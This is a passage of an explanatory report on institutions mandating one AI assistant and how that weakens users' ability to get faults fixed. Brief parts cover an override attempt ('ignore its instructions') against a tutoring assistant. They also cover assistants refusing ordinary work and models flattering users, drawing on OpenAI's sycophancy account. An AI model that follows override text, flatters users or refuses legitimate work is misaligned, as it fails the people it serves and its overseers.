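# Institutional mandates to use a single AI system and their effect on user voice

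## What it means to require one AI assistant, and who has a say

A single-assistant mandate is an institution's rule that approves or requires one AI assistant for its members' work and excludes the others. An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, that answers questions, drafts and summarises text, and can carry out some tasks on a computer. Employers, public bodies and universities mostly adopt these mandates for practical reasons involving data and money. Under a mandate, someone who finds the assistant poor can no longer switch to another and has to persuade somebody to make a change.

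Sweden's Government Offices (Regeringskansliet), which comprises the Prime Minister's Office and the ministries, introduced such a rule on 26 October 2026. Since then staff have had no direct access to OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude from their work computers. The ban covers the web browser versions, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). The aim is to concentrate AI use in tools the employer has approved, Jørgenrud wrote in *Sverige strammer inn på KI* (2026). Microsoft Copilot is the best known of these, and anyone who tries to open a blocked service is redirected to Copilot, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

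The stated reason is security. Mikael Wettercrantz, the office's director of digitalisation, wrote on its intranet that using AI services without an agreement could have "consequences for our information security", as quoted by the news agency TT in Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026). Some employees had been using assistants whose makers had no agreement with the office about the information they received, as Il Post reported, whereas Copilot had passed a risk assessment that resulted in extra safeguards. The office has withheld those safeguards from publication for security reasons, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). According to PCWPlus' *A svéd kormányzat blokkolta a ChatGPT-t és a Calude-ot biztonsági okokból*, whatever an official types into a service without a business contract goes to outside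 servers over which the state has little control, perhaps outside the European Union, and the provider may use it to improve its models.

The worry had some basis. An internal review at the Swedish Transport Administration found that staff had entered sensitive information into ten different AI tools, as Dolejš noted in *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*. The Tax Agency and the National Board of Institutional Care, which runs compulsory care homes, had already introduced their own blocks, and the Enforcement Authority, which collects debts, was considering one, according to Dagens PS. The Government Offices had earlier blocked the Chinese assistant DeepSeek.

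Some of the staff, however, can still use both ChatGPT and Claude through Intric, an internal platform that the office developed itself, according to the account in Dagens PS. Dolejš wrote as if every employee had this option, but Dagens PS, InternetUA and PCWPlus all limited it to part of the staff, which is the safer reading. The rule therefore changes how officials with Intric reach the models, while their colleagues lose access altogether. This makes Sweden an impure example of a single-assistant mandate.

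Nearly all of this comes from one report. Ekot, the news desk of the public broadcaster Sveriges Radio, had seen internal information from the office and published it on 23 October. TT relayed Ekot. InternetUA cited Ekot and a report by SVT, the public television broadcaster, while Jørgenrud and Dolejš both linked to the Sveriges Radio report. Because the articles rely so heavily on one source, their agreement across half a dozen languages is weaker confirmation than it looks. The disagreement over Intric probably arose in retelling.

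### Degrees of compulsion

Institutions vary widely in how strongly they push their members to use a particular assistant. The mildest form is to supply one assistant by default. KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, gives every employee and student Microsoft Copilot Chat, according to KTH's *AI services*. The university also has ordering routes for ChatGPT Edu and Claude for Education, but students cannot use them, so it provides students with only one assistant. This does not by itself forbid students from having private accounts elsewhere.

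A stronger form is to approve one assistant and prohibit the rest in a written policy. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, did this in early 2024, when it barred its staff from ChatGPT but let them use Copilot (Hogg, *Britain’s Social Security has banned its staff from using ChatGPT*, 2024). The ban was in the department's Acceptable Use Policy, which sets out what anyone with access to its systems may do. A rule like this works only to the extent that people obey it. It is also easy to undo. By May 2025 the department had reversed the ban and kept only the part about DeepSeek (Trendall, *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*, 2025).

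Technical blocking, the Swedish method, takes the decision away from individual employees. The network blocks the connection whether or not they have read the policy or agree with it. But blocking works only on the institution's own machines.

The last degree is a requirement to use the assistant at all. This is easy to confuse with a rule about which assistant to use. An employer may require staff to use AI without specifying a product, or specify a product without requiring anyone to use it. ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad*, an opinion piece, gives examples of the first kind. In mid-2025 Julia Liuson, who led the Microsoft division responsible for the programming tool GitHub Copilot, told staff in a memo that "using AI is no longer optional" and urged managers to consider AI use when judging performance. The consulting firm Accenture reportedly told senior managers that it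 would consider "regular adoption" of AI in promotions. As ITPro describes them, neither example concerned which assistant staff used. Amazon's rule on which coding assistant its engineers use is of the second kind.

The difference affects how much room a dissatisfied user has. With a default, an approval list or a block, the user can still decline to use the assistant and do the work by hand. This is burdensome, but the institution might notice the fall in use. If the employer also counts use towards promotion, the employee has to keep using the tool whatever they think of it. Users have the least room when the employer both limits them to one product and requires them to use it.

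Many institutions do not mandate one AI assistant. Each Australian federal agency manages access to services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude according to its own risks, under the Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools*. The US Senate has approved three assistants for its staff.

### Four parties to the arrangement

A person who pays for an assistant privately is both its buyer and its user. Under a mandate, the buyer and the user are different, and this report distinguishes four roles. The user is the employee, civil servant, student or pupil who works with the assistant. The institution is the employer, school, university or public body that chooses, pays for and configures it. The vendor is the company that sells it to the institution. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, which produces the answers.

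Vendor and developer may be the same firm, as when a university buys ChatGPT from OpenAI. With Copilot they have sometimes been different, with Microsoft as the vendor and OpenAI as the developer. When the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Copilot in spring 2024, having already banned the free version of ChatGPT, Nover (2024) pointed out that the two ran on the same large language model. An institution that forbids ChatGPT and permits Copilot may therefore be choosing between contracts and security arrangements more than between models, which is consistent with the reasons Wettercrantz gave in Stockholm. Having a separate vendor and developer also means that an official who complains about how the model answers could have two organisations between them and the engineers who trained it.

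"The institution" is usually several offices, and Canada's federal government has written down what each one does. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Microsoft Copilot for Work (Web Browser Chat Based Application) Policy Implementation Notice*, addressed to the people who manage desktop computers across the federal administration, lets each federal institution choose whether to make Copilot for Work available. Shared Services Canada, the government's central IT provider, has already bought the licence as part of a wider package of Microsoft tools. To offer Copilot, an institution must first switch on Microsoft's enterprise data protection setting, then activate Copilot in the sidebar of the Edge browser, and let people sign in only with government identities. Users may enter only unclassified information. Institutions should tell employees when the tool is available, support them in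 using it properly and point them to the government's guide on generative AI. The Secretariat may audit which institutions have enabled it.

In Canada, one body pays, another sets the conditions, and a third decides and configures the product. Employees are involved only at the end, when they are to be notified and supported. The notice gives federal employees an e-mail address for information about the notice itself, but no procedure for reporting a bad answer or asking for a different product.

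Whoever configures an AI assistant has power over its users, who seldom notice that power until it is used. In early 2025 Intraservice, which runs shared services for the city of Gothenburg, decided to close Copilot temporarily for city staff while it looked into the security of such tools. The city's own technicians, not Microsoft, began turning the product off in stages on 30 January. Göteborgs Stad's *Microsoft Copilot* gave no date for its return.

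The choice can also be made above the institution. The US State Department replaced Claude with ChatGPT after President Trump ordered departments to stop using Claude, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*. Anthropic had refused to allow Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance. In April 2026, after a federal judge in California granted an injunction, federal workers who had lost Claude for Government began to hear that they could log in again, as Swift reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (2026). The dispute had little to do with how well Claude served the people using it.

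The consequences of mistakes fall differently again. Employees at the Swedish Social Insurance Agency were reported to the staff disciplinary board for disclosing sensitive personal data through Google Translate, and the board passed the matter to a prosecutor, according to Green's *Använde Google Translate på jobbet* (2026). Both the employees and the citizens whose details they had entered were at risk. An approved assistant presumably gives users some protection against this kind of trouble, provided that they respect the limits on what they may type into it. It protects them much less against a wrong answer. The review at the Transport Administration also found staff who had handled generated answers badly, according to PCWPlus. An official who copies a false statement into a decision will normally have to answer for it, even though they had no part in choosing the tool.

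### Why institutions settle on one

Data protection is the reason public bodies give most often, and it is a good one. A civil servant who pastes a case file into a free chatbot has given it to a company that has no agreement with the state. A contract can specify where the vendor processes the text, how long it keeps it and whether anyone may train a model on it, but it cannot control what people type. Intraservice closed Copilot even though Gothenburg already had Microsoft's data protection terms, citing the risk that users would enter sensitive information.

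A single assistant is also easier to support. The institution can write one set of instructions, train its helpdesk on one product and run one course. It can also give people a clear rule about what they may use. Staff in Stockholm have such a rule, whereas Jørgenrud's newspaper began asking the Norwegian authorities in late October 2026 whether their staff could use open AI services on work machines and had no clear answer by 6 November.

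Price also favours a single assistant. Canada's departments already have Copilot for Work through a licence the government has bought, so any rival would be an additional purchase. An institution that buys every seat (one user's licence) from one vendor is a bigger customer to that vendor than if it split the seats among four, so it can expect more bargaining power.

Universities can also argue for a common tool on grounds of equal access. If the university supplies nothing, students with money subscribe to the best assistant on the market and the others use free versions. A common tool such as KTH's gives everyone at least the same basic access. To justify excluding other tools, the argument must also assume that private subscriptions would bring the inequality back, and a university cannot easily prevent students from using them at home.

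Finally, an institution can keep and later check records of an assistant that it runs under contract, but it can do very little of this for private accounts. This matters particularly for public bodies. Swedish law gives the public a general right to see official documents, and in September 2026 the government ordered an inquiry into how that right applies when agencies use AI and outside cloud services. Regeringskansliet's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026) gives the terms of reference. The Swedish government therefore thought the law needed clarifying even where an agency uses an approved assistant.

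Not all of these reasons favour a single product. Support and price favour having few assistants. Data protection and record-keeping require that every assistant in use be under contract and properly configured, and Intric suggests that an institution can arrange this for more than one developer. Each additional assistant needs its own risk assessment, settings and monitoring, so a small agency may reasonably decide that it has the resources for only one. An institution that gives security as its reason for having one assistant is often also relying on this argument about resources.

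### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for describing the users' position come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how firms and other organisations learn that they are getting worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns. Voice means trying to change the product or organisation from within, by complaint, protest, vote or negotiation. Loyalty is an attachment that makes dissatisfied people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. Loyalty in this sense presupposes that people could leave, so it doesn't describe an official in a Stockholm ministry who uses Copilot because the network blocks the alternatives. Their continued use is no evidence that they like it. They could resign from the ministry, but hardly anyone changes jobs because of an AI assistant. The institution can still exit by letting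 the contract lapse or buying from another supplier. A user who wants a different or better assistant therefore has to start by convincing their own employer or university.

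## What leaving tells a vendor, and what happens when users cannot leave

Hirschman's argument begins with a firm whose product has got worse by accident. The managers don't yet know about the fault but would fix it if they did. Some customers buy elsewhere, which lowers the firm's revenue, while others keep buying and complain. Either reaction can alert the managers, and Hirschman wanted to know when each works.

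A cancellation gives a firm little information, since the customer doesn't explain it, but the firm can't easily ignore the drop in revenue the following month. A complaint can include more detail, such as which task went wrong and when. But complaining takes the customer time and effort, and managers can leave a complaint unread without losing anything straight away.

How quickly customers leave also matters. If nobody leaves, revenue holds up and managers see no reason to act, but if everybody leaves at once, the firm collapses before it can fix anything. Hirschman thought a firm did best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns the managers, and inert ones, whose payments keep the firm going while it fixes the problem. He also described a case in which departures achieve nothing because several competing firms have the same fault. Each firm loses dissatisfied customers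 to the others and picks up theirs, so revenue stays level everywhere. People who keep changing AI assistants because each one invents references may be in this position.

The customers who care most about quality tend to be the first to notice a decline and leave, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman's best-known example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The shippers with the strongest reasons to press for a better railway sent their goods by road, and the state covered the railway's losses. He made a similar argument about parents who take their children out of bad state schools.

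The best reason to think a single-assistant mandate could strengthen voice is that dissatisfied users have to stay. A translator or programmer who would have cancelled within a week now has a strong reason to complain. Exemptions weaken this effect. If the Swedish officials who can still use ChatGPT and Claude through Intric are also the most demanding users, Copilot has lost its sharpest critics in the Government Offices, much as the railway lost its shippers.

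### More complaints, or silence

Hirschman made two claims about what happens when leaving becomes harder, with opposite implications for voice. The first is that people turn to voice, since complaining is the only option left to a monopoly's dissatisfied customers. The second is that their complaints become less effective, since a monopolist can ignore customers who cannot leave. In his words, "the effectiveness of the voice mechanism is strengthened by the possibility of exit".

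The claims are logically compatible, because one is about how willing people are to complain and the other is about whether complaining does any good. But people who expect to be ignored may not bother to complain, so being unable to leave can silence them. If both claims hold, complaints should be rare where leaving is either effortless or impossible, and most common somewhere in between. For a user under a mandate, leaving is close to impossible.

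Hirschman's book treated complaining as a burden and leaving as generally free of one, except for loyal customers. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, he thought he had underrated voice, partly because the effort of complaining can itself be rewarding. Some people like taking part in a protest and would do it with little hope of success, so their complaints don't depend on any threat to leave.

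### When a complaint gets an answer

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's argument into a game between a citizen and a government, though the players could also be a customer and a firm. Before the game starts, the government has taken away a benefit that the citizen had, valued at 1. The citizen can leave, stay and say nothing, or complain. If the citizen complains, the government either restores the benefit or ignores the complaint. If it ignores the complaint, the citizen then decides whether to leave or stay.

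E is what leaving is worth to the citizen, where staying silently is worth 0. L is what the government gains from keeping the citizen, and c is what the citizen loses by complaining. L and c are always positive, but E can be negative. Clark and colleagues call staying silently "loyalty", but they mean only the behaviour, not the attachment Hirschman meant.

| What happens | Citizen receives | Government receives |
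|---|---|---|
| Citizen leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Citizen stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| Citizen complains, government gives the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| Citizen complains, government ignores it, citizen leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Citizen complains, government ignores it, citizen stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving the game starts with its last move. A citizen whose complaint has failed has already lost c, so they leave if E is above 0 and otherwise stay. The government can predict this. If it expects the citizen to stay, ignoring the complaint brings it 1 + L and giving way brings only L, so it ignores the complaint however much it values the citizen. If it expects the citizen to leave, it gives way only if L is greater than 1. The citizen can predict the government's response too, and complains only if the government will give way and 1 − c is at least E.

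Suppose that complaining costs 0.2, leaving is worth 0.3 and the government values the citizen at 1.5. The citizen complains, the government gives up the benefit, worth 1, to keep the citizen, and the citizen ends up with 0.8. If leaving is worth −0.5 instead, the government can keep both the citizen and the benefit, so it would ignore a complaint and the citizen never makes one, even though the government still values the citizen at 1.5. If leaving is worth 0.9, the citizen leaves without complaining, because even a successful complaint would bring only 0.8. This case corresponds to Hirschman's quality-conscious customers.

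A complaint therefore gets an answer only when the person complaining could credibly leave and the other side would be worse off if they did. Clark and colleagues conclude that Hirschman had the causal order backwards when he wrote that people decide whether to leave based on what voice might achieve. In their model, what voice can achieve depends on the prospect of leaving. In later work, which they quote, Hirschman accepted that an important customer's threat to leave can powerfully reinforce their voice.

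This harsh result assumes that the government took the benefit on purpose and gains by keeping it, whereas Hirschman assumed that the firm had slipped by accident and wanted to know about it. Clark and colleagues use this difference to explain why Hirschman expected more from voice where people can't leave. Both situations arise with AI assistants. When an update makes an assistant worse at summarising tables, the vendor gains nothing from the fault, and a clear report may be enough to get it repaired. When a vendor moves users to a model that is cheaper to run, or lowers the number of requests they can make, the vendor saves money for as long as the change lasts. A complaint about that gives the vendor no new information, so it needs to be backed by a threat.

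The game also shows why silence is poor evidence of satisfaction, since people who expect nothing from complaining stay as quiet as people who are content. Clark and colleagues give the example of East Germany, which most observers thought was stable until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989. Once East Germans could leave, they also began to protest in large numbers, and the government turned out to depend on them. Similarly, an IT department that receives few complaints about the only assistant it provides has little evidence that people like it.

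Frequent complaint is also hard to interpret. In an extended version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit. It doesn't take it from citizens it needs who could leave, so the most powerful citizens never have to complain. In both versions nobody makes a hopeless complaint, though real people plainly do. Clark and colleagues account for this by making the citizen unsure how much the government needs them. Some citizens then complain, find they have misjudged, and get nothing.

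### One relationship becomes two

A private subscriber deals directly with the company that sells the assistant. Under a mandate, the user deals with the institution, and the institution deals with the vendor.

In the user's relationship with the institution, E is the value of resigning or of transferring to another university, which is far below zero for almost everyone. If the institution benefits from leaving things as they are, the game predicts that it will ignore the user. Often it doesn't, because an employer pays for an assistant to get work done and a bad one wastes staff time. That makes the employer closer to Hirschman's firm, which would fix the problem if it knew. But to act on a complaint, somebody has to test alternatives, repeat the risk assessment and perhaps tell a director that last year's purchase was a mistake. The institution avoids that effort by doing nothing, and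 in the game the avoided effort counts as the benefit.

Users also have to act together. An official who spends a week documenting bad answers does all the work, while any improvement benefits every user. Clark and colleagues deliberately leave this problem out, and say that solving it may be necessary for influence but is far from sufficient. Organising doesn't give users a way to leave.

An institution has more leverage over the vendor than an individual user does. A vendor barely notices when one private subscriber leaves, but it loses far more when a ministry does. The institution can threaten to leave when its contract ends, provided that switching costs aren't so high that the threat is empty. A mandate therefore replaces thousands of individual threats to leave, each negligible alone, with one large threat that the institution controls.

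An institution's threat to leave a vendor adds weight to users' complaints only if the institution cares enough to raise those complaints. Its negotiators may care most about price, data protection and outages, while the people using the assistant may care more that it writes stilted Swedish or refuses to discuss a medical record they are entitled to read.

Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of effort as exit, including what other researchers call neglect, and a mandate rarely prevents this kind of exit. An official may go back to writing summaries by hand, or quietly use an assistant that the institution has not allowed. If the licence has a fixed price per seat, the vendor receives the same money and saves the cost of running the model, while the institution pays for something its staff don't use.

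### Ten thousand subscribers and one licence

Suppose that 10,000 people each pay $20 a month for an assistant, and that about 100 of them cancel in an ordinary month. The vendor then releases an update that makes the assistant worse at long documents, and 400 subscribers (4%) cancel that month.

The vendor has 400 cancellations, each with a date. If people decide independently, chance would normally move the monthly figure only about ten above or below 100, so a jump to 400 in the days after an update is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The vendor also knows which plan these people had and perhaps how heavily they used the product. It has lost $8,000 a month in revenue and has a good idea when the trouble began. To learn that long documents are the problem, it still needs somebody to complain or some way to examine what went wrong.

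Suppose instead that the same 10,000 people work for one institution, which has bought 10,000 seats at the same price under a contract with eleven months left. The same update would have driven away the same 400 people, but now nobody cancels. Revenue stays at $200,000 a month, and the contract guarantees the vendor another $2.2 million whatever the users think of the update.

Eleven months later, the institution makes a single decision about whether to renew. By then the vendor has released many updates, and the institution is also weighing price, security and the difficulty of switching. If 96% of its staff were content, it will probably renew. The vendor then sees none of the departures that would have warned a consumer business, and can learn about the 400 who were dissatisfied only by other means.

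If the update had instead made the assistant useless for most of the staff, the institution could threaten to withdraw $2.4 million a year at once, which no private subscriber can do. A vendor with a thousand institutional customers will also see some contracts end every month, but each customer's decision reflects a whole year's experience, so the vendor will struggle to trace it to a particular update. Institutional licences mostly hide faults that are small, recent or confined to a minority of users, and these are the faults that a vendor could repair most cheaply if it heard of them early.

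### What airlines and telephone companies show

Economists have tested Hirschman's claims in markets where the number of alternatives varies from place to place. The most detailed test, *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017), covers Twitter messages posted to or about the seven largest US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. The sample contains 3.86 million messages, after removing reposts, messages about things like sports arenas named after airlines, and a few abnormal days.

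They measured quality by the number of an airline's flights from a city on a given day that left more than 15 minutes late or were cancelled. They measured how hard an airline was to avoid by its share of the flights from that city. For the main analysis, they used the 36% of messages whose authors gave a sufficiently precise home city in their profiles. They compared airlines within the same city on the same day, so that a snowstorm affecting every carrier would not distort the result. Because a hub always has more flights and messages than a small station, they measured both delays and messages against what was normal for that airline in that city.

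People complained more when service got worse. A one-standard-deviation rise in delays and cancellations went with a 0.078-standard-deviation rise in messages. The relationship was stronger for messages that mentioned punctuality, for very negative messages, and where passengers had fewer alternatives. The same deterioration produced about 85% more messages for an airline with 30 to 50% of a city's flights than for one with under 15%, and more than twice as many for an airline with over half. Airlines with 15 to 30% hardly differed from those with under 15%. The journal version, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman's *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (2021), reports the same pattern.

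On its face this supports the claim that people complain more when they can't easily leave. Gans and colleagues offer a different explanation, however, and it matters for mandates. In their model, a customer complains because the airline will offer something to keep the customer's future business. An airline that dominates a city charges higher fares and earns more from each passenger, so it has more to lose when one goes. The arrangement can last if

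δm / (1 − δ(1 − s)) ≥ C

where m is the profit margin on one purchase, s is the chance that something goes wrong with it, C is the cost of complaining, and δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with this one. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and s is 0.1. With a margin of $100 the left side comes to about $474, so the airline can credibly promise enough to make even a troublesome complaint worthwhile. If strong competition cuts the margin to $5, the figure falls to about $24, and a passenger whose complaint would take $30 worth of effort just books with somebody else next time.

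The model needs at least two firms. With only one, a customer who leaves dissatisfied soon comes "crawling back", as Gans and colleagues put it. The airline knows this, so it may offer too little to make complaining worthwhile, and voice can disappear. Their data can't test that prediction, because even the dominant carriers had competitors. For instance, US Airways competed with Delta in Atlanta, where Delta had a hub. The finding that complaints increase as alternatives decrease therefore comes from places where some alternative remained, and it doesn't cover employees whose network blocks every assistant but one.

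The airlines' replies fit the claim that firms answer the customers they need. Airlines publicly answered 21.4% of the messages for which replies could be traced, and 34.7% of those that used the airline's account name. They were more likely to answer people from cities where the airline had more than 30% of the flights, and people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. These figures exclude private replies and all messages sent to US Airways, whose account had closed before the researchers collected the data on replies.

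People who received an answer were also more likely to write again. The answer may have encouraged them, or airlines may tend to answer people who already write often. If answers do encourage complaints, complaints to a helpdesk that never replies will fall, however bad the assistant is.

A firm can answer a complaint without improving its service. Miller (2016), commenting on an earlier draft of the study, asked whether voice helps to discipline firms and whether it can replace exit. The study measured what causes complaints, but not whether the airlines that received more of them became more punctual. Users under a mandate would most want to know whether complaints lead to such improvements.

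The other test comes from local telephone service in the United States, as competition was growing. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo first showed that, in theory, more competition could lead to either more complaints or fewer. They then examined complaints in a large dataset that followed markets over time, and found considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture that switching replaces complaining as an industry becomes more competitive. According to Gans and colleagues, who discuss the version published in 2015, the complaints went to the national regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, and the analysis accounted for customers' perceptions of service quality.

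So the telephone evidence also favours the claim that closing the exit produces voice. But a complaint to a regulator differs from a message to an airline, because a regulator can put pressure on a company whether or not the customer can leave. A customer with no alternative therefore still has a reason to write. The result is weak evidence about complaints that go only to the company, but it suggests that people who cannot leave will complain when somebody with authority over the company is there to hear them. For an employee with one permitted assistant, the institution could fill that role if it is willing to act.

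### Customers who could cancel

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows how quickly a company can respond to customers who pay for their own subscriptions. On Thursday 7 August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model many people used in ChatGPT, and introduced its successor, GPT-5. It also replaced the menu for choosing a model with a system that chose one for users. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that this disrupted some people's carefully built workflows and that several announced they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest.

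Many others complained that the new model was colder. One Reddit post accusing the company of a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. By Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He also promised higher limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and a label showing which model was answering. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that he announced GPT-4o's return on Tuesday, five days after its removal.

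Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes a post in which Altman admitted that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some features of GPT-4o. That sounds like Hirschman's firm, which learns of its mistakes from its customers. The terms of the return look more like the game. BTW Media's *GPT-4o returns after GPT-5 backlash but with conditions* noted that subscribers to the paid Plus plan got GPT-4o back, while free users stayed with GPT-5. Free users could leave just as easily, but OpenAI had less to lose if they did.

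Nobody outside the company can say how much of this was due to cancellations. The reports mention people who announced that they were leaving but give no total, and the public anger was embarrassing in itself. It is clearer that the complaints explained what people missed, which a list of cancelled accounts could not have done, and that the cancellations showed some of those people were serious.

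OpenAI ended this concession in February 2026, when it retired the older model from ChatGPT. BTW Media had reported that the model would stay only while demand continued. Subscribers' ability to leave had won them some months with a model they liked, without giving them a lasting right to it.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI should have given way. One protester quoted by Platformer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. But a company guided by cancellations learns what people enjoy, and they may enjoy an assistant that flatters them or makes them dependent on it. Clark and colleagues similarly argue that there is nothing inherently good about governments giving way to those who can leave. An institution between users and vendor can usefully filter what users ask for. A university, for example, has good reason not to pass on its students' demand for an assistant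 that will write their essays.

Users under a mandate may also benefit when other people leave. If a developer supplies the same model to private subscribers and to institutions, it could respond to subscribers' cancellations by fixing a fault for everyone. This works only for faults that both groups encounter. If an assistant misreads a Swedish agency's benefit forms, or refuses ordinary questions because of a university's own settings, private subscribers won't cancel over it. The developer then has to rely on reports from people who can't cancel.

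## How users normally change an assistant, and which routes an institutional licence closes

Users can give an assistant instructions in a conversation, which take effect at once and affect nobody else. They can also help to change the underlying model, so that everyone gets different answers a few months later. Developers learn what to change from ratings, users' conversations, experiments with new versions and public comment. An institutional licence still lets users give instructions, within limits the institution sets, but it weakens or closes several of the ways to change the model, mainly for privacy reasons.

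### Whose instructions come first

A civil servant who finds an assistant's summaries long-winded can ask for three sentences, and the next summary will probably be shorter. The request becomes part of the text the model responds to but doesn't change the model itself, so its effect ends with the conversation unless the product stores it as a standing preference.

That text usually contains other people's instructions too. Whoever built the product can place instructions ahead of the conversation, often where the user can't see them, and developers train their models to rank these against the user's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has five levels of authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, mostly forbid things such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, rank next, followed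 by instructions from the customer who built the product and then the user's own requests. Guidelines come last and are defaults on matters such as tone, which the model can drop when the context suggests the user wants something else.

OpenAI calls the customer at the third level a "developer", even though the customer may be a school that has never trained a model. One of OpenAI's examples is an assistant that tutors a ninth-grade pupil in maths and has been told to give hints but withhold the solution. If the pupil tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the assistant should keep giving hints. The pupil has less control than a private subscriber would, and most teachers would approve of that limit.

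Anthropic's ranking is similar but looser. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, distinguishes Anthropic from the "operators" who build on its models and from users. It says Claude should treat an operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer" and follow a restrictive instruction even when the operator gives no reason, if a legitimate business could plausibly have one. The example is an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers won't take a remark about fog as advice on delays. An operator can also stop users from changing how Claude behaves, including the language it replies in.

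An institution writes these instructions itself if it builds its own assistant on a developer's model. If it instead buys seats in a vendor's finished product, it gets only the settings the vendor offers, and the vendor's instructions may also take priority over the user's.

OpenAI gives its customers this much freedom because it trusts that those who restrict users too heavily will be "less competitive in an open market". This safeguard relies on exit, which is reasonable for a recipe app because an annoyed cook can download another one. It barely applies to a university, which won't lose its students to a competitor if it restricts its only approved assistant too heavily.

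OpenAI relies on exit a second time in the same document. In its consumer products, it promises to be transparent about the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encourages administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to do the same but doesn't require it, and adds that users "can always access a transparent experience" through the consumer products. OpenAI revised the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* alters the ranking.

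### When elsewhere is blocked

Askell and Carlsmith list several things Claude should do by default whatever the operator wants. It should direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should refuse to deceive users in ways that could cause them real harm, help with clearly illegal acts against them, or demean them. It should be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, "so they can seek assistance elsewhere".

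Under a mandate, users may be unable to switch to another assistant. The Swedish Government Offices' network redirects staff to Copilot when they try to open ChatGPT. An institution that licenses ChatGPT can similarly restrict which ChatGPT workspaces people use. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes Workspace Blocking, in which the institution's network adds to each request a line naming the workspaces it allows. The block also covers personal workspaces, according to Diladele's *Restrict ChatGPT to Corporate Workspaces*, a manual for a web filter that can add the line. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* explains that the owner of an Enterprise workspace can separately stop people from switching between work and personal accounts in the app.

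These restrictions don't apply to an employee's own phone on their own connection. If the work assistant won't discuss a worrying symptom or a dispute with a landlord, the employee can ask a different assistant there, so for private matters the protection works much as Askell and Carlsmith intended.

A private account is much less useful for the job itself. If an assistant refuses to summarise a case file because it describes violence, the official can't properly paste the file into a private account. They can ask a colleague or the helpdesk, or read the file themselves. An open refusal is still useful because it is easy to report, whereas a vague summary might have hidden that something was missing. But the assistant needn't give a reason, so the official may not know whether the institution's settings or the developer's training caused the refusal. The institution and the developer could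 plausibly each send the complaint to the other.

Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. The protections are training goals, and a user whose assistant ignores one has no contract with the developer to cite.

### How a rating becomes a different answer

Each user has to repeat or store instructions. Changing what an assistant does for everyone usually means training the model further, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company takes a base model already trained on a large amount of text and fine-tunes it on good responses written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

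People can't score every response that training produces, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and training adjusts these numbers until they predict the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

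1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A is ahead by 1 and about 88% if A is ahead by 2. Once the reward model predicts choices well, it can score answers that no person has read. Developers can also turn thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward signal, although each rating applies to a single answer and doesn't compare it with another.

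A single rating therefore has almost no effect. Someone who marks down a bad summary is unlikely to get a better one the next day as a result, but a pattern across many thousands of ratings can change how the next version behaves.

Under a licence, the institution may decide whether users can rate answers at all. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains how account owners can switch thumbs ratings on or off for their whole organisation with the "Rate chats" setting. An institution might well switch them off, because a rating is of little use to the developer without the conversation it refers to, and that conversation may include a client's medical history. OpenAI says more generally that administrators of managed ChatGPT accounts may be able to restrict or disable features.

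When ratings are turned off, users lose the easiest way to tell the developer that an answer was bad. An institution can arrange a replacement, such as the feedback inbox that US federal contracts require, but someone has to think of it when negotiating the contract.

### The update that ratings helped to spoil

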